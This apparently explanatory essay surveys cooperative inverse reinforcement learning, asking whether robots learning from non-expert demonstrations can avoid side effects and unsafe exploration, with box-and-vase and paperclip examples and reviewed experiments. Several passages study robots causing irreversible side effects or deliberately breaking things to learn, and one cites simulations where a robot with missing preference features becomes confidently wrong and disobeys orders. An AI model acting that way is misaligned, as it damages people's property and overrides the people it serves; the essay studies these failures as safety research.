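# Learning from non-expert demonstrations in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to avoid side effects and unsafe exploration

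## The two safety problems and the proposal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework for building robots, and AI systems more broadly, that help a person without knowing at the outset what that person values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward. Only the human knows the reward at the start, so the robot has to infer it, largely from what the human does. Most methods that learn from human behaviour assume the human is an expert at the task. The proposal is to let a CIRL robot learn from non-experts, in the hope that it will do less damage both while it works and while it is still learning.

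Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The *state* is the situation the world is in at a given moment. For a household robot, it includes where the robot stands, what it is holding, and where the furniture is. When the robot takes an *action*, the state changes and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good or bad that step was. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The robot tries to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Someone has to specify the reward first, and people are bad at specifying it.

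Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a *demonstration* (also called a trajectory), a recorded sequence of someone's states and actions, and infers the reward that the person was pursuing. This requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward. The classic assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration-by-expert", is that the person collected the most reward available. Even then, the answer is rarely unique, because many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Another problem is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the inferred reward as its own will try to get coffee for itself. CIRL avoids this by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

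### Two ways to do damage

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard statement of both safety problems, using a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. In one, the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. This is a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not require. It happens without any malfunction because the robot's reward depends only on dirt, which implicitly values the vase at zero, so even a small time saving outweighs the loss of the vase.

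A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no designer will think of everything else in an office that the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets it could short out or walls it could scrape. Amodei and colleagues argue for treating the problem in general instead of task by task, because a side effect such as knocking over furniture is probably bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a room partly reflects what people want. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome, however, and a robot that avoids disturbing anything is safe but not very useful.

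*Unsafe exploration* is a different problem. A learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of them cause serious or irreversible harm. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods do not prevent this, because they occasionally pick actions at random or assume untried actions are good until shown otherwise. Engineers often hard-code safeguards, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible disasters and the designers know all of them in advance.

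The two problems have different causes. Side effects come from a wrong reward, so they would persist even with unlimited data and perfect learning. Unsafe exploration can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because the robot does not yet know which actions lead where. A method that recovers the human's reward perfectly therefore deals with the first problem but may do nothing about the second. The problems overlap somewhat in CIRL because the robot is partly uncertain about the reward itself, and it might break a vase to find out whether anyone cares about it.

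### Where the proposal comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains both halves of the idea in separate places but does not connect them. Its discussion of side effects covers penalties on the robot's impact and, briefly, "multi-agent approaches". These approaches start from the view that side effects matter because they harm other people's interests, so a robot that understood those interests would need no separate rule against side effects such as breaking vases. Amodei and colleagues name CIRL as one such approach, but add that the field was "still a long way away from practical systems" with a rich enough model to avoid side effects in general.

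The other half is in the discussion of exploration. A robot that can learn from "expert trajectories of near-optimal behavior" may have little need to explore. Where it does need to, a small set of demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and the robot could explore only within a limited distance of that policy.

A few months later, both ideas appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a survey that Richard Mallah wrote as input for a 2017 conference. Mallah lists CIRL among the ways to avoid negative side effects, on the grounds that it can help keep people happy with the resulting changes to their environment. Under safe exploration, he writes that the region of states surrounding a user's demonstrations is "typically a safe space to explore". He calls the demonstrator a "user" instead of an expert, though it is not clear that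 he meant anything by the change.

This should not count as a second opinion, because the survey acknowledges borrowing heavily from Amodei and colleagues and gives no argument for the remark about safe states. The survey also warns that IRL may not scale safely because real demonstrators are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". That counts against the remark about safe states, since the area around an incompetent person's demonstration is safe to experiment in only if that person happened to stay away from danger.

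The proposal combines the two suggestions but doesn't require the demonstrators to be experts. A robot in a CIRL game watches ordinary people do tasks and infers what they value, including things left out of the task description. It then uses the same demonstrations to decide where it can experiment safely.

### Why drop the word "expert"

One reason to learn from non-expert demonstrations is that, as *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) observes, fully optimal, noise-free ones are rarely available in practice. Many systems treat imperfect demonstrations as optimal. Checking demonstrations also takes work, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a great deal of existing data becomes usable once nobody has to verify that it shows optimal behaviour.

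Recordings from electric vehicles, for example, mix drivers of very different skill, and nobody knows which drivers are skilled. According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), existing methods for such data tend to assume that the demonstrators are equally skilled and mostly optimal, that somebody has labelled the good demonstrations, or that each person's skill is known beforehand. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) made a similar criticism, describing earlier methods as needing either labels on the failures or a majority of experts.

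The second reason is that experts succeed, so their demonstrations seldom pass through the states that a robot must learn to avoid. This would hold even if experts cost nothing. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot trained on successful runs has little guidance once it strays close to a wall.

Experts steer clear of danger, so their behaviour gives some information about it, but it is a poor guide to how bad the danger is. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tested this in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. From 10,000 simulated demonstrations, a standard IRL method located both the cliff and the goal but massively underestimated the penalty for falling. In a second version, the demonstrators could give up some reward for surer footing,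 and did so near the edge. With that signal, 100 demonstrations were enough to recover a severe penalty. However, the second version also used a different inference algorithm with a cap of 1,000 on rewards, and some of the recovered severity may come from the algorithm. The underestimate in the first version is still a concern for learning about catastrophes from people who avoid them.

None of this shows that non-expert demonstrations are better. They cover more of the dangerous ground, and they are harder to interpret.

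### The box and the vase

A small example, adapted from one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, makes the difficulty concrete. A robot has to carry a box across a room. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase. A detour takes 6 steps and leaves the vase whole. Each step costs 1, and breaking the vase costs θ (theta), which is either 0 or 10. The human knows which. The robot does not, and begins by giving each value a probability of one half. The total costs are:

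| | Vase is worthless (θ = 0) | Vase matters (θ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 14 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |

The side-effect problem arises when a robot's designer specifies only a penalty for steps. The robot then always takes the short route, which breaks the vase. If the vase matters, the robot saves 2 in step penalties but loses 10. The robot could instead find out whether the vase matters by breaking it and watching the owner's reaction, but this is unsafe exploration because it loses 10 half the time and the damage is irreversible.

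Watching an expert would settle it for nothing. An expert here is someone who earns the most reward available while acting as if no robot were learning, so an expert takes the short route when θ is 0 and the detour when θ is 10. (The example is kind to the robot in allowing only two values. If θ could be any number, a detour would show only that the vase is worth more than 2, which is the cliff problem in miniature.)

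### Four kinds of non-expert

Now suppose the robot sees a person of unknown skill take the short route and break the vase. If the person is an expert, the vase is worthless. If not, the same behavior can have several other explanations.

The person may value the vase but have slipped. This is a *noisy* demonstration, and the usual model assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a demonstrator "noisily expert". Such noise is fairly harmless because if the person usually takes the detour, the slips will average out over repeated demonstrations.

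A *systematically mistaken* demonstrator is a harder problem. For example, a person who values the vase but wrongly believes the detour is blocked will take the short route every time. If the robot attributes this to preference, or to preference plus random errors, each demonstration will make it more confident that the person doesn't value the vase.

Mistaken guidance can still be useful if the learner can discover where it is wrong. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulated task in which a point mass has to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The "expert" followed the shortest path on a map, ignored the slipping, and never reached the goal. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm without guidance never left the start. A learner that could follow the expert's route and depart from it where it failed reached the goal in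 98.5% of episodes, compared with 28% for the best of three rival methods. But this learner could discover the expert's mistakes because it received the true reward for reaching the goal, and falling through the simulated ice only ended the episode. A CIRL robot can't check guidance against the true reward, because it is trying to infer that reward.

Other demonstrations are *failed or unsafe*, such as when a person breaks a vase and the robot is told that they regret it. The robot should not copy these actions, but it can learn from the recording which outcome to avoid. Wang and colleagues treat collisions this way. Their robot uses both successes and collisions to estimate how good each situation is, but imitates only the actions from successes. This method reduced collisions without lowering the success rate. Simply pooling the two kinds of data did not help. In simulation, pooling gave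 a collision rate of 14.8%, against 12.3% for the same algorithm trained on successes alone, though results varied between runs by about as much as that difference.

A demonstration can also succeed at the task but be unsafe, as when a driver arrives on time by running red lights. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start with a small set of trajectories known to be bad and a large set that all complete the task but mix safe and unsafe behavior. Their algorithm learns a cost function that assigns higher costs to the bad set, then imitates the mixed set while keeping the predicted cost below a limit. The resulting policies were safer than those of competing methods and performed about as well at the task. However, someone must first identify the bad trajectories, and side effects such as a broken vase are not labeled in advance.

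Finally, the demonstrator may be inefficient on purpose, to give an *instructive* demonstration. Someone who wants the robot to notice the vase might carry the box right up to it, back away and go round, taking 8 steps when 6 would do. A robot expecting an expert would struggle to explain the two extra steps, which are the most informative part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, again using coffee as an example, point out that making a cup efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. They prove that in some CIRL games the human does better by departing from expert behaviour, and conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do so.

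These categories need different treatment, such as averaging over many demonstrations, or working out what the person believed or was trying to convey. One person may supply all of them in an afternoon, and the robot has only the recordings to tell them apart.

### The search for a test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the whole proposal by measuring both side effects and harm during exploration in a CIRL game with non-expert demonstrations. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) comes closest, addressing both safety problems in small grid worlds. Its agent asks a "parent" to choose between possible actions when it is somewhere unfamiliar, and later to compare clips of the agent's behaviour.

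In the exploration test, the agent could fall into water and die. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it died about 2,300 times on average before reaching an optimal policy. With the most cautious version of the parenting method, it died 0.6 times on average and asked the parent about 49 questions. To test side effects, Frye and Feige used a box that the agent could push irreversibly into a corner, and they relied on the parent never to approve of this.

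However, the study has no CIRL game, and its agent learns from answers to questions instead of demonstrations. The parent was also a program that gave perfect feedback, unlike a non-expert. Frye and Feige object to approaches like the proposal because inferring a reward from human input does not by itself prevent unsafe exploration. They argue that the agent may still try dangerous actions repeatedly while it learns to maximise that reward. The proposal can answer this objection only if the demonstrations also restrict where the robot experiments, which again raises the question of whether a non-expert's surroundings are safe.

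Other work addresses smaller parts of the problem. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) avoids side effects by seeking a policy that does well under every reward consistent with the demonstrations, but the demonstrators are experts. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also plans cautiously over many possible rewards, but mentions CIRL only as related work. DeepMind (2019) addressed unsafe exploration with a method in which users judge hypothetical behaviour, so the agent can learn about unsafe states without visiting them.

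Research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has continued, mostly under the name "assistance games". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated play. Its guarantee covers total reward over the whole run but sets no separate limit on harm along the way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies a human and a robot taking turns placing blocks, leaves suboptimal human moves out of its analysis because they are exponentially less likely whatever the human wants, but a robot learning from a non-expert should expect such moves.

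## Setting up the game and giving demonstrations

Before a robot can learn from a clumsy or helpful demonstrator, someone has to specify the game they are playing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by eight elements. The table lists each one with its counterpart in the box-and-vase example.

| Element | Meaning | Box and vase |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states the world can be in | Where the box is, and whether the vase is whole |
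| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Carry the box one step, or wait |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | The same |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Steps always succeed, and the short route breaks the vase |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ | 0 and 10 |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | −1 for each step, −θ for breaking the vase |
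| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and each θ | One half for each θ |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1, which makes later rewards count for less | 1, so no discounting |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players observe the state and choose an action. They see each other's actions and receive the same reward, and T determines the next state. A solution gives each player a policy, and the best pair of policies has the highest expected discounted reward. Because the players share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, even though neither aim is written into the game.

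The definition lets the robot's policy depend on every past state and action, but not on past rewards. Otherwise the robot could break the vase once and determine θ from the reward it received.

The definition also assumes that the human knows θ from the start, which is not always true of people. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell mentions someone from a society that has neither tea nor coffee. That person's first choice between the two is poor evidence of what they like, and a robot that treated it as settled could keep making the wrong drink. Similarly, some non-experts know how to carry a box but have not yet found out which breakages they mind.

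### Why the robot only has to remember its belief

A robot that has watched fifty people carry boxes can plan using only one probability for each value of θ, instead of all the recordings. These probabilities are its *belief*, and a theorem about how CIRL games differ from other games with private information shows that they are sufficient.

In most cooperative games with private information, each player has to keep track of what the other knows, what the other thinks they know, and so on. General planning methods for these games take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game has only one piece of private information, θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes. Both players observe everything else.

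Theorem 1 uses this to turn the two-player game into a problem with one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see and so does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "take the short route if the vase is worthless and the detour if it matters". The human looks at θ and follows the rule. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by giving out matching actions and rules, and the players can reproduce any of the coordinator's plans by working out the instructions themselves. So the coordinator's best plan is also the best pair of policies.

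The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Each hidden state is a combination of a world state and a value of θ. Earlier work showed that a planner in a POMDP can act optimally using only its probabilities for the hidden state. This implies Corollary 1: there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and the human uses both of these and θ itself.

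The reduction does not make planning easy, because the coordinator has to choose one robot action and a human action for each possible θ. If each player has two routes and θ has two values, there are 8 combinations. With ten values of θ there are 2,048, although faster algorithms avoid going through them all.

When the robot learns from non-experts, the weak point is how it forms its belief. It computes how likely the human's action was under each θ, which requires knowing the human's policy. The imaginary coordinator supplies that policy, but the robot has no such source for a stranger with a box. If its model of the demonstrator is wrong, its belief will be wrong too, and it can't redo the calculation if it has discarded the recordings.

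A demonstrator who wrongly thinks that the detour is blocked is also acting on a belief that the robot cannot see and that θ does not include. The robot would have to treat the error as another hidden quantity and keep probabilities for it as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their theorem and practice. They distinguish computing the best pair of policies from "solving" the game, because the computation assumes that somebody could program both players.

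### Learning first, acting later

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat teaching by demonstration as a two-phase special case of the game and call it apprenticeship CIRL. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot learns about θ. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

Once deployment starts, the robot gets no more evidence about θ, so according to Theorem 2 it should act as if θ were equal to its mean under the robot's belief. The expected reward of a fixed plan is the average of its reward under each θ, weighted by the belief. If the reward is linear in θ, this average equals the plan's reward under the mean θ, so both quantities rank plans in the same order. The argument fails if the robot can still learn about θ, because the best plan might then be to gather information and adjust its actions accordingly.

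In the vase example, let p be the robot's probability that the vase matters. The mean of θ is 10p, so the short route has an average penalty of 4 + 10p, and the detour has a penalty of 6. The robot takes the detour whenever p is above 0.2. At p = 0.15 it takes the short route despite a 15% chance of destroying something that matters, so acting on the mean is dangerous when harm is irreversible.

### When an expert demonstration is the wrong one

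In the apprenticeship game, the robot's best response to an expert is ordinary IRL. It infers a belief about θ, then maximizes reward under the mean of that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a human facing such a robot should keep behaving like an expert, and they constructed a small game about office supplies in which the human should not.

The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

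An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this and sees two staples. It concludes that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, while 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Ninety of either item are then worth only 45, and 50 of each are still worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

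Now let θ be 0.49. The expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot follows with 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less than the expert's, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

The same comparison gives the full range of θ in which the human should choose one of each. Two staples lead to a total of 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two values are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The game treats staples and paperclips alike, so the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds the human's best move is one of each, which an expert would almost never choose.

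This proves Theorem 3, that in some games the human does better by departing from expert behaviour. The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. If the human makes one of each, θ now lies between the two thresholds, but its mean is still 0.5, so the mixed batch is still best. A robot that assumed the human was following expert behaviour would wrongly conclude that θ was exactly 0.5, but it would still make the mixed batch.

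The theorem only proves that such games exist, and in this one the gain from teaching is small. With an expert, the two players together earn an average of 69 over all values of θ, and instructive demonstrations add about 0.27. All of the gain comes from the 11% of cases in which the human barely cares which item to make. Teaching helps in those cases because the robot will act on a much larger scale than the human did. The same could be true of side effects. Someone moving a single box may hardly care about scuffing a wall, but a robot that will move thousands of boxes needs to know about that slight preference.

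### The grid experiment

In larger games it takes too long to work out the human's best reply exactly, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that describe a state, such as how many vases are in pieces. The weights are θ. An IRL robot of the kind they consider ends up choosing a policy whose feature totals match those in the demonstration. An instructive human therefore picks the trajectory τ that maximises

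φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the feature totals along the trajectory, and φ_θ is the average totals the robot would expect from someone whose true parameters were θ. The first term is the reward that the demonstration earns. The second penalizes a demonstration that is unrepresentative of θ, and η sets the penalty's weight.

They tested this in a grid world. A simulated human steered for the first half of the game, starting in the middle of the map, while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Each feature measured closeness to a particular point on the map, and both players knew where the points were. The researchers sampled 500 sets of reward parameters at each of two difficulties, 3 features and 10 features, and compared instructive demonstrations with expert ones on the same rewards. The robot always used the same standard IRL algorithm.

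There were three measures, and lower is better for all of them. The main one was *regret*, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew θ. The second was how far the behaviour implied by the inferred reward diverged from that implied by the true reward (the KL divergence between the two distributions over trajectories). The third was the distance between the inferred and true rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the figures.

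| | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence in behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

In an example map with two good areas, the instructive human visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the highest reward was but little else.

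With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters, but the distance between the inferred and true rewards hardly changed. The robot performed well on this map without having learned most of what the human valued, and the errors in its reward might have caused much more regret on a different map. Errors about side effects could go unnoticed in this way.

A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot assumed the human to be. The rationality parameter β (λ in the original paper) is zero for a robot that expects random behaviour and infinite for one that expects perfect behaviour. With instructive demonstrations, regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When β is near zero, the robot expects almost the same random wandering whatever θ is, so it learns almost nothing. When β is very high, it expects the same best trajectory for many different θs, so the human can't show it which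 is right. Assuming some noise lets the robot distinguish rewards by how strongly they favour each option.

The human in these experiments was a program. It was given the exact value of θ and the robot's inference algorithm, and it used both to select its demonstration. The results show how much a good teacher could help, but they are not evidence that people teach this way.

### Do people teach this way?

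People change their behaviour when they mean to teach. The clearest evidence is from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which compared people doing a task with people showing it to somebody else. It gives the example of a cook preparing chicken. A cook working alone will wash their hands, but a cook with a pupil makes sure the pupil sees it, because the washing teaches the pupil to avoid the side effect of raw meat touching other food.

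Their model of showing has three layers. First, a person doing a task usually picks good actions. Second, an observer who assumes this infers the reward from those actions. Third, a person showing the task is more likely to pick a trajectory the more probability it would lead that observer to assign to the true reward.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. The task was designed partly so that reaching a goal would reveal which one it was, leaving no obvious need to take a special route. People in the showing group still favoured routes that ruled out the other goals early, taking them on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials for each of two goals, compared with 1.05 in the doing group.

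The second experiment, with another 60 people, is closer to the problem of side effects. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points when stepped on, which makes eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones would have worked, and doubled back. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. When Ho and colleagues gave the recordings to a standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching, it recovered the true rewards better overall from the showing group.

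This supports the prediction that users will depart from expert behaviour, but two features of the design limit how far the result applies to robots. The showing group expected another person to learn from them, and people might teach a robot differently. Also, the extra wandering on safe tiles lost no points, and the two groups won about the same number. The human in the paperclip game has to give up some reward to teach. This experiment did not test whether people will do that, or how much they will give up.

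### When the robot guesses wrong about the teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that taking people's teaching into account is riskier for a robot than it seems, because the robot may not know who is teaching. In their terms, a *literal* human is just doing the task, while a *pedagogic* human is choosing demonstrations to inform a robot. A literal robot assumes a literal human, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one.

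One of their examples is also about a side effect. The robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, then puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, is certain that grass is forbidden because a teacher would otherwise have crossed it, but this certainty is unfounded if the person was not teaching.

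Milli and Dragan prove that, for any game in which the players share a payoff, the four pairings have a fixed order. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic ones, and U for the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best reply to H₁, so it does at least as well against H₁ as R₀ does. H₁ is by definition at least as good as H₀ when the robot is R₀. And R₀ is the best reply to H₀, so R₁ can't beat it there. It follows that mistaking a teacher for a doer is never worse than mistaking a doer for a teacher. (It need not be better. In the paperclip game the two kinds of robot behave identically, so the mistake costs nothing either way.)

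They then tested both robots on the recordings from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

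One reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 90% of the people in the doing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers with that 70% mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

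Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model that blended literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the demonstrations far better, but a robot using it inferred rewards no better than before. Milli and Dragan show with a small counterexample that a model can even be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring the reward behind it. Predictive accuracy depends on every detail of what people do, including details that have no bearing on what they want.

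Lazarski and Fisac defend the pedagogic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In their block-building game, the human and the robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack, while a tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. Each new block scores +1 if it is in the right place and −1 if it is not.

Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives that shape a probability of only 25%. The human puts a block beside the stack. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do this half the time, so a literal robot raises its probability for the wide shape to at most 40%, however rational it assumes the human to be. It then puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot still completes the tall shape, so the human has no way to correct it.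 A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have avoided the ambiguous move, concludes that the human wants the wide one, and builds it.

Both arguments hold in this game, as working through the four pairings shows. With the same 25% starting probability and perfectly rational players, the average rewards out of a possible 2 are:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
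| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic robot | 1.25 | 2 |

The pedagogic robot outperforms the literal robot if more than a third of people teach exactly as its model predicts. Simulated teachers can do this, and in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), artificial teachers who avoided ambiguous demonstrations raised the accuracy of goal inference from 82% to 100%. But Lazarski and Fisac had no human subjects, and the people in the tile experiment evidently did not teach as the model predicted, since the pedagogic robot did not do better there. The literal robot looks like the safer default until someone has a model of teaching that does better on real demonstrations.

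For side effects, it also matters which way the robot errs. Misreading the walker on the pavement makes the robot too careful about grass, which does little harm. But a pedagogic robot can also read too much into the absence of a warning. If someone carries a box past a vase without visibly avoiding it, the robot may infer that the vase doesn't matter, because a teacher would have made a point of avoiding it if it did. The person may have been moving the box without trying to teach anything.

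### Choosing the features and instructing the demonstrator

The robot's designer has to decide what θ covers before the first demonstration. If θ has no entry for vases, no demonstration can teach the robot to care about them. The robot will also mistake an expert demonstrator for a non-expert. For example, a robot that counts only steps will conclude that a careful person who takes 6 steps where 4 would do is inefficient. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell accepts that in some cases a robot cannot tell from observation alone whether the human is irrational or cares about something the robot has left out.

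He also describes simulations of a robot that receives orders and may disobey them. When its model of the human's preferences included irrelevant features, the robot eventually learned to ignore them. When relevant features were missing, it could become confidently wrong and might disobey on the first round. Hadfield-Menell proves a related result in his thesis: with an incomplete model of preferences, a robot that acts on its own judgement keeps making mistakes indefinitely. So it is better to include too many possible side effects than too few. Sockets, walls, furniture and noise should each have a weight in θ, even if most of the weights turn out to be zero. However, more features make teaching harder. In the grid experiment, going from 3 features to 10 raised the regret after instructive demonstrations from 0.2 to 4.3.

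Every feature in θ also has to vary during the demonstrations. In an example from the thesis, two possible humans have the same preferences except that one likes lava and the other hates it, and nothing the human does in the demonstration area changes how much lava they encounter. An expert therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and the robot has no basis for later choosing between an area with lava and one without. Similarly, a demonstration in a room without a vase provides no evidence about vases, however skilled the demonstrator.

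This suggests asking people to work in rooms where they can avoid the hazard by taking detours of different lengths. If the same person accepts detours of 2, 5 and 9 extra steps, keeping the vase intact must be worth more than 9 steps to them, and the robot can learn this without anyone breaking a vase. The showing group in the tile experiment suggests also asking people to touch the things that are safe. If the robot sees a person deliberately brush past the curtains and then keep well away from the vase, it learns about both.

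However, a non-expert's odd movements do not always reflect their preferences. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) recorded 40 non-experts in a public place using a robot to put toppings on ice cream. Their demonstrations were inefficient partly because they made errors with the controls and partly because they were trying things out. The study also tested having demonstrators report what percentage of the task was complete. These reports helped to identify behaviour that was unproductive but harmless, and giving them took no extra time or effort. A robot could use the reports to avoid mistaking a control error for a preference.

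Training demonstrators may help more than urging them to do well. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that novices without guidance began with large, extreme movements towards the target, and later adjusted the direction of their movements but mostly not the size. Guided novices improved, and the improvement lasted and carried over to other skills. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, gave novices similar guidance on how to teach a motor skill in 8 demonstrations. The robot's learning improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills that the novices had not practised. Both studies concern how to move, and we don't yet know whether people can learn as readily to demonstrate what to avoid.

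In the lava example, two routes through the demonstration area are equally good, so the human and robot could agree that one means "lava is good" and the other means "lava is bad". The human could then tell the robot which is true without taking a worse route. But the opposite code would work just as well, and a robot that had learned it would head for the lava when the human signalled that lava is bad.

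## Inferring the reward when mistakes are random

Someone carries the box across the room three times. She takes the detour twice, but on the third trip she takes the short route and breaks the vase. An expert would have taken the same route every time, so the robot needs a model in which people make mistakes. The usual model of noisy demonstrators, the Boltzmann model, gives each action this probability:

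P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and then act as well as possible. The sum runs over all actions a′ they could have taken. β is the rationality parameter, which is higher for more reliable people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a form of noisy optimality, in which the person's best guess is right and only the execution varies.

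The robot then uses Bayes' rule to turn the model into a belief:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / P(D)

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume, as is standard, that a person's choices are independent once the Q-values are fixed. The probability of the set of demonstrations D, written P(D | θ), is then the product of the probabilities of the separate choices. The probabilities of how the world responds to each action cancel out because they don't depend on what the person values.

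### The same three trips, two conclusions

With only two routes, the probability of a detour depends on its advantage over the short route, which is −2 if the vase is worthless and +8 if it matters. The table shows the calculation for the three trips at two values of β, starting from even odds that the vase matters.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour if the vase is worthless | 0.27 | 0.40 |
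| Chance of a detour if the vase matters | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Chance of the three trips if it is worthless | 0.053 | 0.096 |
| Chance of the three trips if it matters | 0.017 | 0.116 |
| Probability that the vase matters | 0.25 | 0.55 |

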